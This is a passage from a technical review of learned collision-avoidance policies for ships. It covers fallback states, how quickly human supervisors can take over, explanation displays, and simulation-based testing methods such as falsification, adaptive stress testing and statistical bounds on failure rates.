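Every safeguard needs a fallback state to bring the ship to when it can no longer operate as planned. A car can often pull over and stop. Krasowski and Althoff note that planners for cars, aircraft and robots rely on states that remain safe indefinitely, but that the COLREGs don't define such a state for ships.

The IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship up to 15 of its own lengths for an emergency stop from near full speed, or about 2.6 kilometres for a 175-metre ship. Simulated ships can stop in much shorter distances. The acceleration limit for the emergency controller in Krasowski and Althoff's study would let their container ship stop from 10 knots in 21 seconds and 55 metres, less than a third of its length. Their controller mostly turns, so this limit may not affect their results, but a fallback designed in that simulator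 could rely on braking power that no such ship has.

A one-knot current setting towards a shoal half a mile away will carry a stopped ship onto it in half an hour. The ship can barely steer without water flowing past its rudder. Under the COLREGs it is still under way until it anchors or makes fast, so it may have to give way to a ship approaching from starboard. If it can't manoeuvre, it has to show the signals for a vessel not under command so that other ships know to keep clear. An automatic fallback that stops the ship therefore has to control its lights and shapes as well as its engine.

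The safest choice depends on where the ship is and what still works:

| Place | Possible fallback | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Open ocean, little traffic | Slow down and keep the bow into the waves | Engine and steering |
| Traffic lane | Continue along the lane, then leave it at a planned point | Steering, position, detection of other ships |
| Harbour approach | Turn back to a waiting area, or anchor | Enough room to turn, or suitable depth and seabed |
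| Narrow channel | Continue slowly to the next wide stretch | Steering, position, often a tug |
| Beside the quay | Hold position or back away | Thrusters |

The table also shows why one emergency procedure isn't enough. A ship that can't determine its position can't return to a waiting area, and one without a working engine can only anchor, and only if the water is shallow enough. Designers need several fallbacks for each part of the route, ordered by how much equipment they require. Calling a person is often one of them, and the next section covers how much time that person needs.

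On some stretches of water, some failures have no good fallback. A large ship that loses steering between two breakwaters may go aground whatever its software does. Checks of the steering, position and traffic therefore have to come before the entrance, while the ship can still wait outside, and it should not go in if any of the three is in doubt.

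## The people who supervise the system

A learned policy can either advise an officer on the bridge, who decides whether to follow each recommendation, or steer the ship while someone on board or ashore watches and takes over when necessary. When it only advises, every decision waits for the officer's check. When it steers, most decisions avoid that wait, but if it meets a situation it can't handle, the person taking over may know very little about what has happened so far.

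### The policy as an adviser

An adviser saves the officer the work of finding a manoeuvre, which helps most when several ships are close. The officer still has to understand the traffic, because judging a recommended turn requires knowing which ships it has to clear. Officers save no time if they work out their own answer and compare it with the recommendation, but if they skip that step they may miss the policy's mistakes.

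*Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) examines a system from the equipment supplier Wärtsilä that suggests manoeuvres to the officer. Its calculations are mainly geometric and assume that other ships keep their course and speed, so it is closer to a conventional planner than to a learned policy. The officer can play a suggested manoeuvre forward on the electronic chart before carrying it out. Nineteen Swedish navigators used the system in simulated encounters and then discussed it in group interviews. The interviews can show what navigators think of such advice, but not how much time it saves. The system follows the COLREGs more strictly than ships in congested areas tend to, so it is meant for open or fairly quiet water, where an officer usually has time to find a manoeuvre without help.

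Fast calculation can even make a policy harder to supervise. The policy on Cui and colleagues' 17-ton vessel chose a heading every second. If an officer took 15 seconds to check a heading from such a policy, it would have made 15 more choices by then, and the latest might differ from the one the officer was checking. To be useful, an advisory system has to keep its recommendation steady until the officer answers, but withdraw it if the traffic makes it unsafe in the meantime.

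### Steering unless someone objects

Seven deck officers in a full bridge simulator supervised a system that steered an 80-metre container feeder. They faced eight traffic situations taken from real ferry crossings of a Norwegian fjord. In each one, the system alerted the officer, drew its intended route on a chart and began the manoeuvre one to two minutes later. The researchers had written the manoeuvres in advance and made some of them dangerous or poor. The officers were supposed to take over in those cases and let the system carry out the other manoeuvres.

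The officers did well in simple encounters, where a turn to starboard made it obvious which ship the system was avoiding. In harder ones, their performance varied widely. One officer took over in seven of the eight situations and another in only two. In one situation, five of the seven officers took over although independent experts had seen no need to. Two of these takeovers brought the ship dangerously close to another, and the officers responsible were still unaware of this when researchers interviewed them afterwards. Needless takeovers can therefore be dangerous, so a test of supervisors should count how often they interrupt good manoeuvres as well as how often they catch bad ones.

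### Taking over from a console ashore

In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) tested 32 people as operators who watched a simulation of *milliAmpere2* from a control room. *MilliAmpere2* is an 8.4-metre passenger ferry built to cross a canal in Trondheim. Sixteen of the participants were licensed navigators and 16 regularly played video games. The ferry's software stopped it to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second boat that would hit it unless the operator took over.

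The table gives the share of operators who took over before the collision, by time available, workload and whether the system warned them.

| Workload | 20 s, warning | 20 s, no warning | 60 s, warning | 60 s, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, fewer than ten other boats | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Three ferries, fifteen other boats | 75% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same experiment and reports that each participant intervened twice. If so, each figure in the table comes from about eight trials, and the difference between 100% and 75% is only two trials. The drop to zero is much harder to attribute to chance. However, the heavier workload added boats as well as ferries, so the results can't separate the effect of supervising more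 vessels from the effect of denser traffic.

Many operators who took over in time still did so badly. Cheng and colleagues called a takeover adequate only if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of the ferry and one boat. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 69% of takeovers were adequate when operators had 60 seconds and 20% when they had 20 seconds. Even with 60 seconds, operators stayed that far from both boats after taking over in only a quarter to a third of cases.

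Veitch and colleagues found that operators were more bored after watching for half an hour than after five minutes, but found only minor effects on performance. Boredom may matter more on a normal four-hour watch. The navigators did no better than the gamers, but this is weak evidence that control rooms can do without navigators, because the task was to move a slow ferry out of the way with a joystick and hardly tested knowledge of the traffic rules.

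### Takeover time in port and at sea

Car drivers take over from automation much faster than ship supervisors. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews experiments with drivers and finds an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. A ship's supervisor has to work out where several vessels are heading before touching the controls. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites first results from highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeover requires more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

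A person who isn't at the controls needs minutes to take over. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked 47 ships' masters about times when an officer had called them to the bridge. A master in that position resembles a crew member called to help an automated ship, because the ship has been running without them. The masters estimated that in an emergency they need 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation. In the most stressful call they could remember, they had needed about 3 minutes and had about 8 available. These figures rely on memory, and people can easily misjudge a few minutes under stress.

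| Person taking over | Time | Distance at 10 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Car driver, average | 2.7 s | 14 m |
| Supervisor of an automated inland vessel | More than 20 s | More than 100 m |
| Master called in an emergency, average estimate | 2.9 min | 0.5 nautical miles |
| Master called in an emergency, longest estimate | 10 min | 1.7 nautical miles |

In the earlier harbour example, detecting the boat and turning the ship take 39 of the 58 seconds, which leaves 19 for the calculation and the person together. Even a supervisor at the controls would probably act too late. At 6 knots, about 38 seconds would be left, which might be enough for that supervisor but not for a master in a cabin. If a policy is to steer into port, the supervisor has to be at the controls and following the traffic before the ship reaches the entrance.

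The two ships in the open-water crossing are 24 minutes from collision. Suppose the system calls the master 12 minutes before the collision and the master orders a 30-degree turn to starboard three minutes later. Assuming the ship turns instantly, the two would pass about 0.55 nautical miles apart, but only about 230 metres apart if the master took ten minutes to give the order. The alarm therefore has to come early enough for the slowest person who might answer it. An alarm tied to the start of the give-way duty in Müller and colleagues' formula would come only seven minutes before the collision, and a master who needed ten minutes would reach the bridge three minutes after the ships collided. Earlier alarms would often be unnecessary, because many of the ships that trigger them will change course anyway.

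Masters also found alarms less helpful than a colleague. In the most stressful calls, they rated the officer's handover effective in 27 of 37 cases and the bridge alarms effective in 18. A ship with an automated watch may have no officer to explain what has happened.

In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) considers it likely that one operator will oversee several ships on long ocean passages. Suppose an operator watches six ships, and each needs ten minutes of help once a day at a random time. About one call in 29, or roughly one every five days, will come while the operator is busy with another ship. Calls will overlap more often if a problem such as a storm or satellite interference affects several ships at once.

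### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, off the US east coast, about 17 miles off course on its way from Bermuda to Boston. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the satellite receiver's antenna cable had come loose soon after departure. The receiver had then switched to estimating the position from heading and speed alone. For more than 30 hours, the autopilot steered by these estimates, which did not account for drift from wind and current. None of the automation used machine learning.

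The officers could have discovered the error. A second receiver, which used radio signals from land, still worked, and a small notice on the satellite receiver's display showed that it was estimating the ship's position. But the officers compared the position on their screen with data from the same faulty receiver, and one of them mistook a radar echo for a buoy he expected to pass. The board named the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge as part of the probable cause, along with poor training and poor equipment design.

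Such reliance is understandable, because the equipment had worked on earlier voyages and checks had seldom found a fault. The supervisor of a learned policy that handled 999 out of 1,000 encounters correctly would also seldom find an error, and would have little practice at handling the one encounter it got wrong. Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond*, warn that newer seafarers on crewed autonomous ships may have less skill and experience than traditional ones. For naval systems, Tate and Cooke suggest that operators may need to take manual control in peacetime to maintain their experience and learn the automation's limits. Officers on a merchant ship could handle a set number of encounters by hand each week, even if the policy would be more efficient.

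### What a policy can show its supervisor

Slides by the classification society DNV (2023) list what a collision-avoidance system can display, including the objects it has detected, its assessment of the risk and its planned actions. The detected objects may be the most useful for a quick check, because an officer can easily see if a fishing boat is missing from the display.

A policy's intended track is harder to display than a planner's. A planner calculates a track before it acts, whereas a policy usually chooses only the next action. To draw the policy's track, a program has to run the policy forward in a simulator and assume how the other ships will move. The displayed track is therefore a forecast, which may be wrong as soon as another ship turns.

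A display of the traffic rule that the policy is following can mislead in a similar way. In Krasowski and Althoff's system, the mask enforces a known rule, so the display can show it reliably. With an unrestricted policy, a label such as "giving way under Rule 15" might have nothing to do with why the ship turned. A confidence figure can also mislead, because the network's probabilities rank its options but don't measure how safe they are.

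*Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (2024) builds the explanation into the training method. The researchers divided the network that predicts future reward into parts, one for each sub-task of collision avoidance, so a display can show how an action changes the predicted reward for each sub-task. The display also shows the danger of collision and the weight each nearby ship has in the decision. This explanation is closer to the real calculation than a label added afterwards, but it will also reflect any mistake in the reward.

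### Do explanations improve decisions?

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tried explanations that compare the chosen manoeuvre with alternatives. Tests with four experienced officers suggested that the explanations help people understand the system's objectives. They were most useful in encounters with several vessels, but they could increase the officers' workload. Jose and colleagues suggest showing them on demand or only in certain situations.

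Among the seven officers in the bridge simulator, those who reported a better understanding of the system's reasoning were no better at judging when to take over. In another experiment, operators performed worse and decided faster when an automated agent gave them extra but ambiguous information about its reasoning, which suggests that they were checking less.

DNV quotes a more encouraging review, which found that such transparency had a "promising effect" on operators' performance without adding to their mental workload, but DNV asks whether this also applies to collision avoidance. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) surveys seafarers about their satisfaction with AI decision support, their trust in it and their willingness to adopt it. Greater trust is an improvement only if the advice is reliable. A better test would show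 officers good and bad manoeuvres, with and without the explanation, and count how many of each they reject.

### Supervising limits instead of single actions

If a supervisor takes 20 seconds to take over, a policy that acts every second makes 20 more decisions that nobody checks before the ship acts on them. This matters less in open water, because a ship turns slowly and the supervisor can often reverse a bad order before it does harm. In a harbour approach, it may be too late to avoid a collision by the time the supervisor understands the situation.

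One answer is for people to supervise the limits within which the policy acts. Before entering a harbour, an officer might allow the policy to steer only below 6 knots, in good visibility, inside a marked area and with no more than four moving vessels nearby. A run-time safeguard can enforce the speed and area limits, while the system calls the officer if visibility or traffic approaches its limit. The officer then makes a few decisions, with minutes to think about each. Tate and Cooke stress that operators also need to know at any moment which decisions are theirs.

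*Foundation models on the bridge* applies this idea using terms from the IMO's code for autonomous ships. If the ship leaves its operational envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state. The study adds a step between the alert and the takeover. A model that interprets images and text proposes one cautious manoeuvre or none, with a short reason, and the operator can override it immediately. The method is meant to give operators more time and eventually let one person supervise several vessels, although the researchers tested it with only one vessel.

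An officer who supervises by monitoring limits is warned only of dangers that the limits describe. If the policy turns the wrong way at 5 knots on a clear day with three boats nearby, it breaks none of the limits above and the officer gets no warning. The officer has to depend on earlier tests of the policy, while the master may still be legally responsible for what the ship does. The takeover experiments described here covered only single encounters, so they offer little evidence of how well people choose or monitor limits.

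Conditions can also exceed some limits without warning. If a fifth boat comes out from behind the breakwater, the supervisor again has 19 seconds at 10 knots. The limits therefore need a margin for the takeover. If the supervisor needs 30 seconds to take over, the policy or its safeguard must be able to keep the ship safe for at least 30 seconds after the alarm. Where it can't, the ship should slow down until it can, or the officer should already be steering.

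## Testing in simulation before sea trials

A supervisor who watches limits instead of single actions depends on tests completed before the ship sailed. Most of those tests take place in simulation, where a collision does no damage and a computer can run thousands of encounters overnight. Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues point out in *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* that trust in the results depends on how many scenarios a team tests and how well those scenarios cover the situations the ship may meet.

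It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort. A team can begin with a standard set of encounters, go on to recorded traffic and random variation, and finish with an automated search for encounters that the policy handles badly. The standard encounters can reveal basic faults, such as turning the wrong way in a simple head-on meeting, without a search.

### Standard encounters

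The Imazu problems are a widely used set of 22 encounters in which own ship meets one to three target ships. Patil and colleagues based the simulations of their velocity-obstacle planner on encounters from this set. Because the set is fixed, teams can compare different methods in identical situations, and it is small enough for a navigator to look at every track. Testing on it reveals basic errors, such as a turn to port where the rules require starboard. But the set is public, so a team can keep adjusting its policy until it passes all 22 encounters, and may learn little about how the policy handles others.

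DNV's Ship Traffic Generator produces larger sets of encounters. According to *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, the user specifies own ship's position, course and speed, the target ship's relative bearing and speed, and the time at which the two ships should meet. The program then calculates the target's route. Combining twelve bearings, five speeds and four meeting times gives 240 encounters with one target ship, 57,600 with two and almost 14 million with three.

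Testers also have to decide which duties to test and, because the COLREGs give few numerical criteria, what counts as a pass. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) considers only encounters in which own ship gives way, and Müller and colleagues also test only give-way duties. A policy could do well in both studies and still turn away when it should hold its course.

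### Scenarios from recorded traffic

AIS records contain situations that a test designer might not think of, such as a tanker passing between ships swinging round their anchors. *JaxNaviSim* is built on about 141 million records from more than 30,000 vessels in the Singapore Strait in 2024. Each recorded passage of a large cargo ship or tanker becomes a test. The policy takes over the ship where the recording begins and has to take it where the real ship went.

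In four anchorage areas, a policy trained to imitate recorded ships reached its destination in 78 to 93% of tests and collided in 20 to 45%. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the arrival rate by up to 8 percentage points but changed the collision rate by less than 1.5 points. In the area with the most collisions, the imitation policy's median closest distance to another hull was 8.5 metres, compared with 76 metres for the recorded ships.

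The same tests show why a team shouldn't judge a policy by how closely it follows the recorded track. A ship can stay close to a safe track and still hit something near it. In one anchorage area, a program that predicts tracks had the smallest average error, about 17 metres, but it reached the destination in only 53% of tests and collided in 24%.

The other ships in these tests normally repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the ship the policy controls. If the policy keeps its speed where the real master slowed down, another ship may run into it, although a real crew would have turned. The replay can also make the policy look better than it is. If a fishing boat turned away from the real tanker, it makes the same turn in the replay, even if nothing the policy did would have prompted it.

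*JaxNaviSim* can instead use copies of the policy to steer all the ships. Collision rates in the strait's traffic lanes and junctions generally rose when it did this. These ships react, but they react as the policy does, which may not be how a crew would.

The AIS records also have gaps. Ships' positions are about three minutes apart, and the simulator joins them with straight lines. A ship at 10 knots covers more than 900 metres in that time, so two ships that overlap in the simulator may have passed each other safely. Boats without AIS are missing. Dangerous encounters are rare, and Krasowski and Althoff found only 49 critical ones in a month of data from the US coast.

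### Random variation

A random generator can produce as many encounters as a team has time to run. In Müller and colleagues' study, the generator draws the goal and the starting positions from areas chosen to produce crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters. The target ship's acceleration and turning vary randomly around zero, so it doesn't sail in a perfectly straight line.

Such tests find failures that are common enough to occur by chance. A failure that happens once in 10,000 encounters has about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs and a 63% chance in 10,000. Many runs are also wasted because no give-way rule applies. Even with starting positions chosen to create encounters, one applied in only 21% of runs with the ordinary policy.

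### Falsification step by step

Falsification is an automated search for scenarios in which the system breaks a stated rule. For each starting position, Müller and colleagues search for the target-ship behaviour that gives the lowest robustness value, which is the margin by which own ship fulfils or breaks its duty.

1. It proposes a series of accelerations and turns for the target. A run has 80 steps of 15 seconds, so the series can contain up to 160 numbers.
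2. It simulates the encounter with the current policy steering own ship.
3. It gives the run a score, where lower is worse for the policy.
4. It uses the scores to propose new behaviour for the target, and stops when own ship breaks the rule or after 320 simulated runs.

The score has to deal with vacuous compliance, in which a ship satisfies the rule because the rule never applied. It is

$$J = \begin{cases} M + \rho_{\text{in}} & \text{if the rule never applied} \\ \rho_{\text{out}} & \text{if it applied} \end{cases}$$

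Here $\rho_{\text{in}}$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ are the input and output robustness described earlier, and $M$ is a large number. The search looks for low scores, so $M$ ensures that any run in which the rule applies scores lower than every run in which it doesn't.

Suppose $M$ is 1,000 and the target first passes far behind own ship, with an input robustness of 50, so the score is 1,050. The search then tries targets that come closer, because they lower the input robustness. Eventually one creates a crossing encounter, and own ship turns 28 degrees where the rule requires 20. Müller and colleagues would convert this 8-degree margin to about 9 seconds at the maximum turning rate, so the score drops to 9. Small changes to the target's approach may then reduce own ship's turn to 12 degrees, which lowers the score to −9 and means the rule has been violated.

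The target has to obey its own rules throughout, because if it could steer into own ship, the collision would not show anything about the policy. When own ship has to give way in a crossing or overtaking encounter, the simulator makes the target hold its course and speed. In a head-on meeting, the target turns about 20 degrees to starboard within 75 seconds, holds that course for another 75 seconds, and then returns to its original course. The search can therefore vary how an encounter begins, but it has little influence once these duties apply.

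Müller and colleagues tried three search algorithms. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) draws a batch of candidates, then shifts and reshapes the distribution it draws from towards the best of them. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far. Simulated annealing makes small changes to a candidate and sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

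They used the search for training as well as testing. In each round of training, the program searches from 16 starting positions and adds the results to a pool of 1,024 scenarios, replacing the oldest. The policy then trains on scenarios drawn from the pool. The search alone can take up to 5,120 simulated runs per round, or 71 days of sailing. To use the method only for testing, a team would keep the policy fixed and run just the search.

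### Results on random and adversarial encounters

Müller and colleagues compared an ordinary policy, trained on random encounters, with three policies trained on counterexamples, one for each search algorithm. They trained each of the four from ten random seeds and tested them all on 10,000 random scenarios and on 10,000 adversarial ones taken from the training pools.

| Measure | Random, ordinary policy | Random, trained on counterexamples | Adversarial, ordinary policy | Adversarial, trained on counterexamples |
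|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% | 26–31% | 26–31% |
| Rule applied (engagement) | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Complied where the rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | At least 71.7% |
| Complied, counting all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% | 57.6% | At least 86.7% |

The comparison on random encounters is fair to the ordinary policy and may even favour it. That policy had trained on the same kind of encounter, and Müller and colleagues tuned the training settings for it in 90 runs, then used them for the other policies. The counterexample-trained policies also had significantly larger safety margins on these encounters, in a statistical test that treated each of the ten training runs as one observation.

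The adversarial set is less neutral because it comes from the training pools of the policies that did well on it. With three search algorithms and ten seeds, only about one scenario in 30 comes from any one policy's own pool, so memorising can't explain much of the result. But these policies, unlike the ordinary policy, had trained on encounters of the same type, so part of the gap between 35.9% and 71.7% reflects familiarity.

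The set came from searches for other policies' mistakes, so it isn't a worst case for the ordinary policy either. To find the weaknesses of one finished policy, a team should run the search against that policy.

The margins also show how the policies fail. Many failed encounters have a value near −20. At the simulated ship's maximum turning rate, a 20-degree turn takes about 23 seconds, so a ship that makes no turn misses its duty by roughly that much. Müller and colleagues interpret the values near −20 as ships that carry on towards the goal without attempting a manoeuvre. The ordinary policy did this more often. Knowing how a policy fails is more useful to an engineer than the compliance rate, because a policy that ignores an encounter needs a different remedy from one that turns slightly too little.

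### How engagement changes the headline figure

If a rule applies in a share $e$ of scenarios and the policy complies in a share $c$ of those, its compliance over all scenarios is

$$C = 1 - e\,(1 - c)$$

The ordinary policy's compliance works out to 1 − 0.661 × 0.641, or 57.6%, on adversarial encounters and 1 − 0.210 × 0.217, or 95.4%, on random encounters. The published figure for random encounters is 95.7% because Müller and colleagues calculate compliance for each of the ten training runs and then average the results.

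So a policy that mishandles more than one relevant encounter in five can appear more than 95% compliant. Even a policy that never gives way would score 95% on a test in which the rule applies in one scenario out of 20. A buyer who is offered a compliance rate should ask for $e$ and $c$ separately.

### What the better compliance costs

On random encounters, the policies trained on counterexamples reached the goal in about 45% of runs, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary policy. Violations fell only slightly, from 4.3 per 100 runs to between 3.4 and 3.7. The retrained policies broke the rule less often in encounters where it applied, but they got into more of those encounters, which nearly cancelled the improvement.

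The trade-off looks much better on adversarial encounters. Violations fell from 42 to about 13 per 100 runs, and all the policies reached the goal in 26 to 31% of cases. Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often a ship will face such encounters, which neither test set measures.

Some of the lost arrivals may be due to the time limit. A run lasts 20 minutes, and the goal is about 10 kilometres away on average. Own ship starts at 7.5 metres a second, and at that speed it covers 9 kilometres in a run. At 10 metres a second, the top of the range that the reward treats as normal, the direct route takes about 16 minutes, which leaves four minutes for giving way and returning to course. Müller and colleagues observe that the counterexample-trained policy makes larger evasive manoeuvres, so it would run out of time more often.

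The goal rate counts a run as a failure if the ship arrives late, never returns to its route, or comes too close to another ship and ends the run. Arriving five minutes late is a minor drawback of obeying the rules, but a ship that never returns to its route is useless. Repeating the test with a 40-minute limit and recording the delay would separate these two cases. Until someone does that, the 45% result is a reason not to use these policies as they are, but weak evidence that good compliance has to reduce arrivals so much.

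### Searching for likely failures

Falsification may return an encounter that breaks the rule badly but would hardly ever happen. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. Kochenderfer and colleagues, who developed it for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance and autonomous cars, argue that designers can't eliminate every failure in such complex surroundings and therefore need to know which ones to expect. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, for example a change of course by the target, the search looks for

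$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

where $p(x_t)$ is the probability of that disturbance. A collision that requires one slight turn by the target scores higher than one that requires three sharp turns. The result is only as good as the probabilities, which should come from real traffic.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* tested a deliberately simple avoidance system this way. When the system detects a threat, it halves the throttle and turns to starboard by a fixed angle, and it can respond to only one ship at a time. A learned policy steers two target ships and can change each one's route up to five times. Its reward favours courses that intercept the ship under test but discourages abrupt turns. Unlike Müller and colleagues' targets, these ships are steered to cause a collision,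 so a crew could fairly object to some of the results.

The researchers trained the attacking policy with three learning algorithms, five times each, on 100 traffic cases. PPO with memory caused collisions in 66.8% of the cases on average, PPO without memory in 65.2%, and soft actor-critic in 51.8%. Training took between five and seven days on average, on 64 processor cores.

Soft actor-critic was the least successful algorithm, but in one case where own ship was much faster than both targets, it was the only one that chose a wide enough angle to intercept it. In two other cases no algorithm caused a collision, because the targets were too slow or too far away, or their possible routes never met own ship's. A search that finds no collisions may therefore mean that the avoidance system is good, that the search is weak, or that a collision was impossible. Using several search methods and checking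 whether an interception was possible would help to tell these apart.

A search policy can also become outdated, as this one did when the researchers replaced the avoidance system. A team that reused its old search policy after a software update could easily mistake the drop in collisions for an improvement in safety.

The weakness in this study was known in advance, and it is less certain that the method can find unknown ones. *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) and *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries* apply the method to ferries' collision-avoidance systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Situational Awareness for an Autonomous Passenger Ferry*, a thesis on how a ferry perceives its surroundings, calls the results promising but concludes that the method's ability to find unforeseen failures needs more evaluation.

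Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2023), cited by Müller and colleagues, used Gaussian processes to test whether existing ship controllers comply with the rules. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that can predict the robustness value of an encounter before it is simulated and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The program simulates the encounter with the most dangerous or most uncertain prediction, updates the model with the result and repeats.

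This search works well when each simulation is slow and a few numbers describe the encounter, such as the target's bearing, distance and speed. With a series of 160 commands, the model would need far too many examples. Unlike the other searches, it also shows which kinds of encounter the team has hardly tested. Adaptive stress testing is better when the danger develops through a sequence of movements and the team has enough computing time to train an attacker.

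### What a clean test can prove

If a policy fails in a share $p$ of encounters, its chance of getting through $n$ independent encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* reports correct behaviour in all 100 runs of each of three encounter types, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% for each type. The predictive safety filter described earlier avoided collisions in all 300 of its random scenarios, which lowers this upper limit to 1%. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the limit would be 3 in 10,000. A single failure in those runs would raise it to 4.7 in 10,000.

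Only encounters that test the rule count towards $n$. If the rule applies in 21% of 10,000 scenarios, finding no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 2,100, or about 1.4 in 1,000. The runs must also be independent. A hundred runs that differ only slightly, as in the risk-based study, provide little more evidence than a single run.

The bound applies to one particular policy. In Müller and colleagues' study, the ordinary policy's compliance on random encounters had a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points across ten training runs. A ship would carry the policy from only one run, so its owner needs test results for that policy rather than the average.

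### Is 93% better than 83%?

In Cui and colleagues' simulated coastal scenario, Sim2Sea succeeded in 93% of runs and the policy with a COLREGs reward in 83%. The difference is probably three runs out of 30, because all eight success rates in the comparison match whole numbers of successes out of 30. If each rate does rest on 30 runs, the results and their 95% confidence intervals (Wilson method) are as follows.

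| Scenario and method | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, Sim2Sea | 28 of 30 | 93% | 79–98% |
| Coast, policy with COLREGs reward | 25 of 30 | 83% | 66–93% |
| Port, Sim2Sea | 27 of 30 | 90% | 74–97% |
| Port, policy with velocity-obstacle reward | 14 of 30 | 47% | 30–64% |

The two intervals for the coast overlap widely. If both policies were equally good, a difference of at least three successes would still occur in about 31% of such comparisons. The team would need roughly 165 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 93% and 83%. The difference in the port is large enough to detect with 30 runs.

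Using the test set to choose a policy can also make its results look better than they are. *JaxNaviSim*'s main results have this problem, but the share of arrivals was only 0.19 points lower on average in the separate check described earlier. That small difference is reassuring for *JaxNaviSim*, whose anchorage areas have thousands of test passages. But in a test with 30 runs, picking the best of several versions could easily add a few points by luck.

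### Comparing a policy with a crew

To judge whether a policy is safer than a crew, testers need to know the collision rate per encounter for crewed ships. Accident reports record collisions but not the encounters that ended safely. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. This supports testing for rule compliance, but testers can't calculate a collision rate from it without the number of encounters.

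Suppose a ship has to give way or stand on ten times a day, or about 3,650 times a year. If a simulation test shows only that the collision rate is at most 3 in 10,000 encounters, the ship could still have up to 1.1 collisions a year, which no owner would accept. To lower that bound to one collision per ship in 100 years, the team would need about 1.1 million encounters without a collision, which is feasible in simulation but not in sea trials.

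A team can also compare a policy with crews directly by placing it in recorded encounters and measuring the distance each kept from other ships. The Singapore anchorage figures of 8.5 and 76 metres come from such a comparison. This method needs far fewer runs than comparing collisions, because every passage yields a distance. However, the ships around the crews were reacting to them, whereas the replayed ships did not react to the policy.

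### Why adversarial results aren't failure rates

In Müller and colleagues' study, the ordinary policy broke the rule in 64% of the adversarial encounters where the rule applied. The search selected those encounters for their difficulty, so the policy wouldn't necessarily break the rule in 64% of encounters at sea.

Suppose that a target turns without warning in one real encounter out of 1,000, and that the policy fails in 60% of those encounters and in 1% of all others. Its failure rate in real encounters is about 1.1%. If a search fills half of its scenarios with sudden turns, the same policy fails in 30.5% of all the scenarios in the search.

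If the team knows how often each kind of encounter occurs in reality and how often the search produced it, it can correct for the difference:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ failed}]$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability of scenario $i$ in real traffic and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test. In the example, each run with a sudden turn gets a weight of 0.002 and every other run gets about 2, which brings the estimate back to 1.1%. Sampling this way is efficient when failures are rare. But an algorithm such as CMA-ES changes its sampling as it runs and stops at the first violation, so its results have no usable $q$. They are still useful as a list of faults to repair and as tests to repeat after every update.

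### Checking the simulator

More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance but do not correct an error in the simulator, which affects every run in the same way. Suppose a policy completes 10,000 simulated encounters without a failure but passes within 30 metres of the other ship in 100 of them. If the real ship starts its turns later than the simulated one and ends up 30 metres closer each time, those 100 encounters become collisions. The real failure rate would be 1%, more than 30 times the bound calculated from the simulated runs.

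A team should record how close each simulated run came to failing, and repeat the tests with a slower rudder, a stronger current and a heavier ship. If a small change to the simulation causes many failures, the system's earlier success held only for a narrow range of conditions.

Reproducing a recorded voyage is weak evidence that a simulator moves ships realistically. The basic model in *JaxNaviSim* specifies how far a ship's position and heading change in each ten-second step. These changes come from the AIS track, so replaying them returns the ship exactly to that track. The model would reproduce a tanker's voyage as well as a speedboat's, but it could also let a tanker accelerate like a speedboat. One of the simulator's alternative models doesn't let a ship move sideways on its own. Its failure to reproduce the recorded tracks is evidence about how the ships moved, whereas the basic model's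 exact replay is not.

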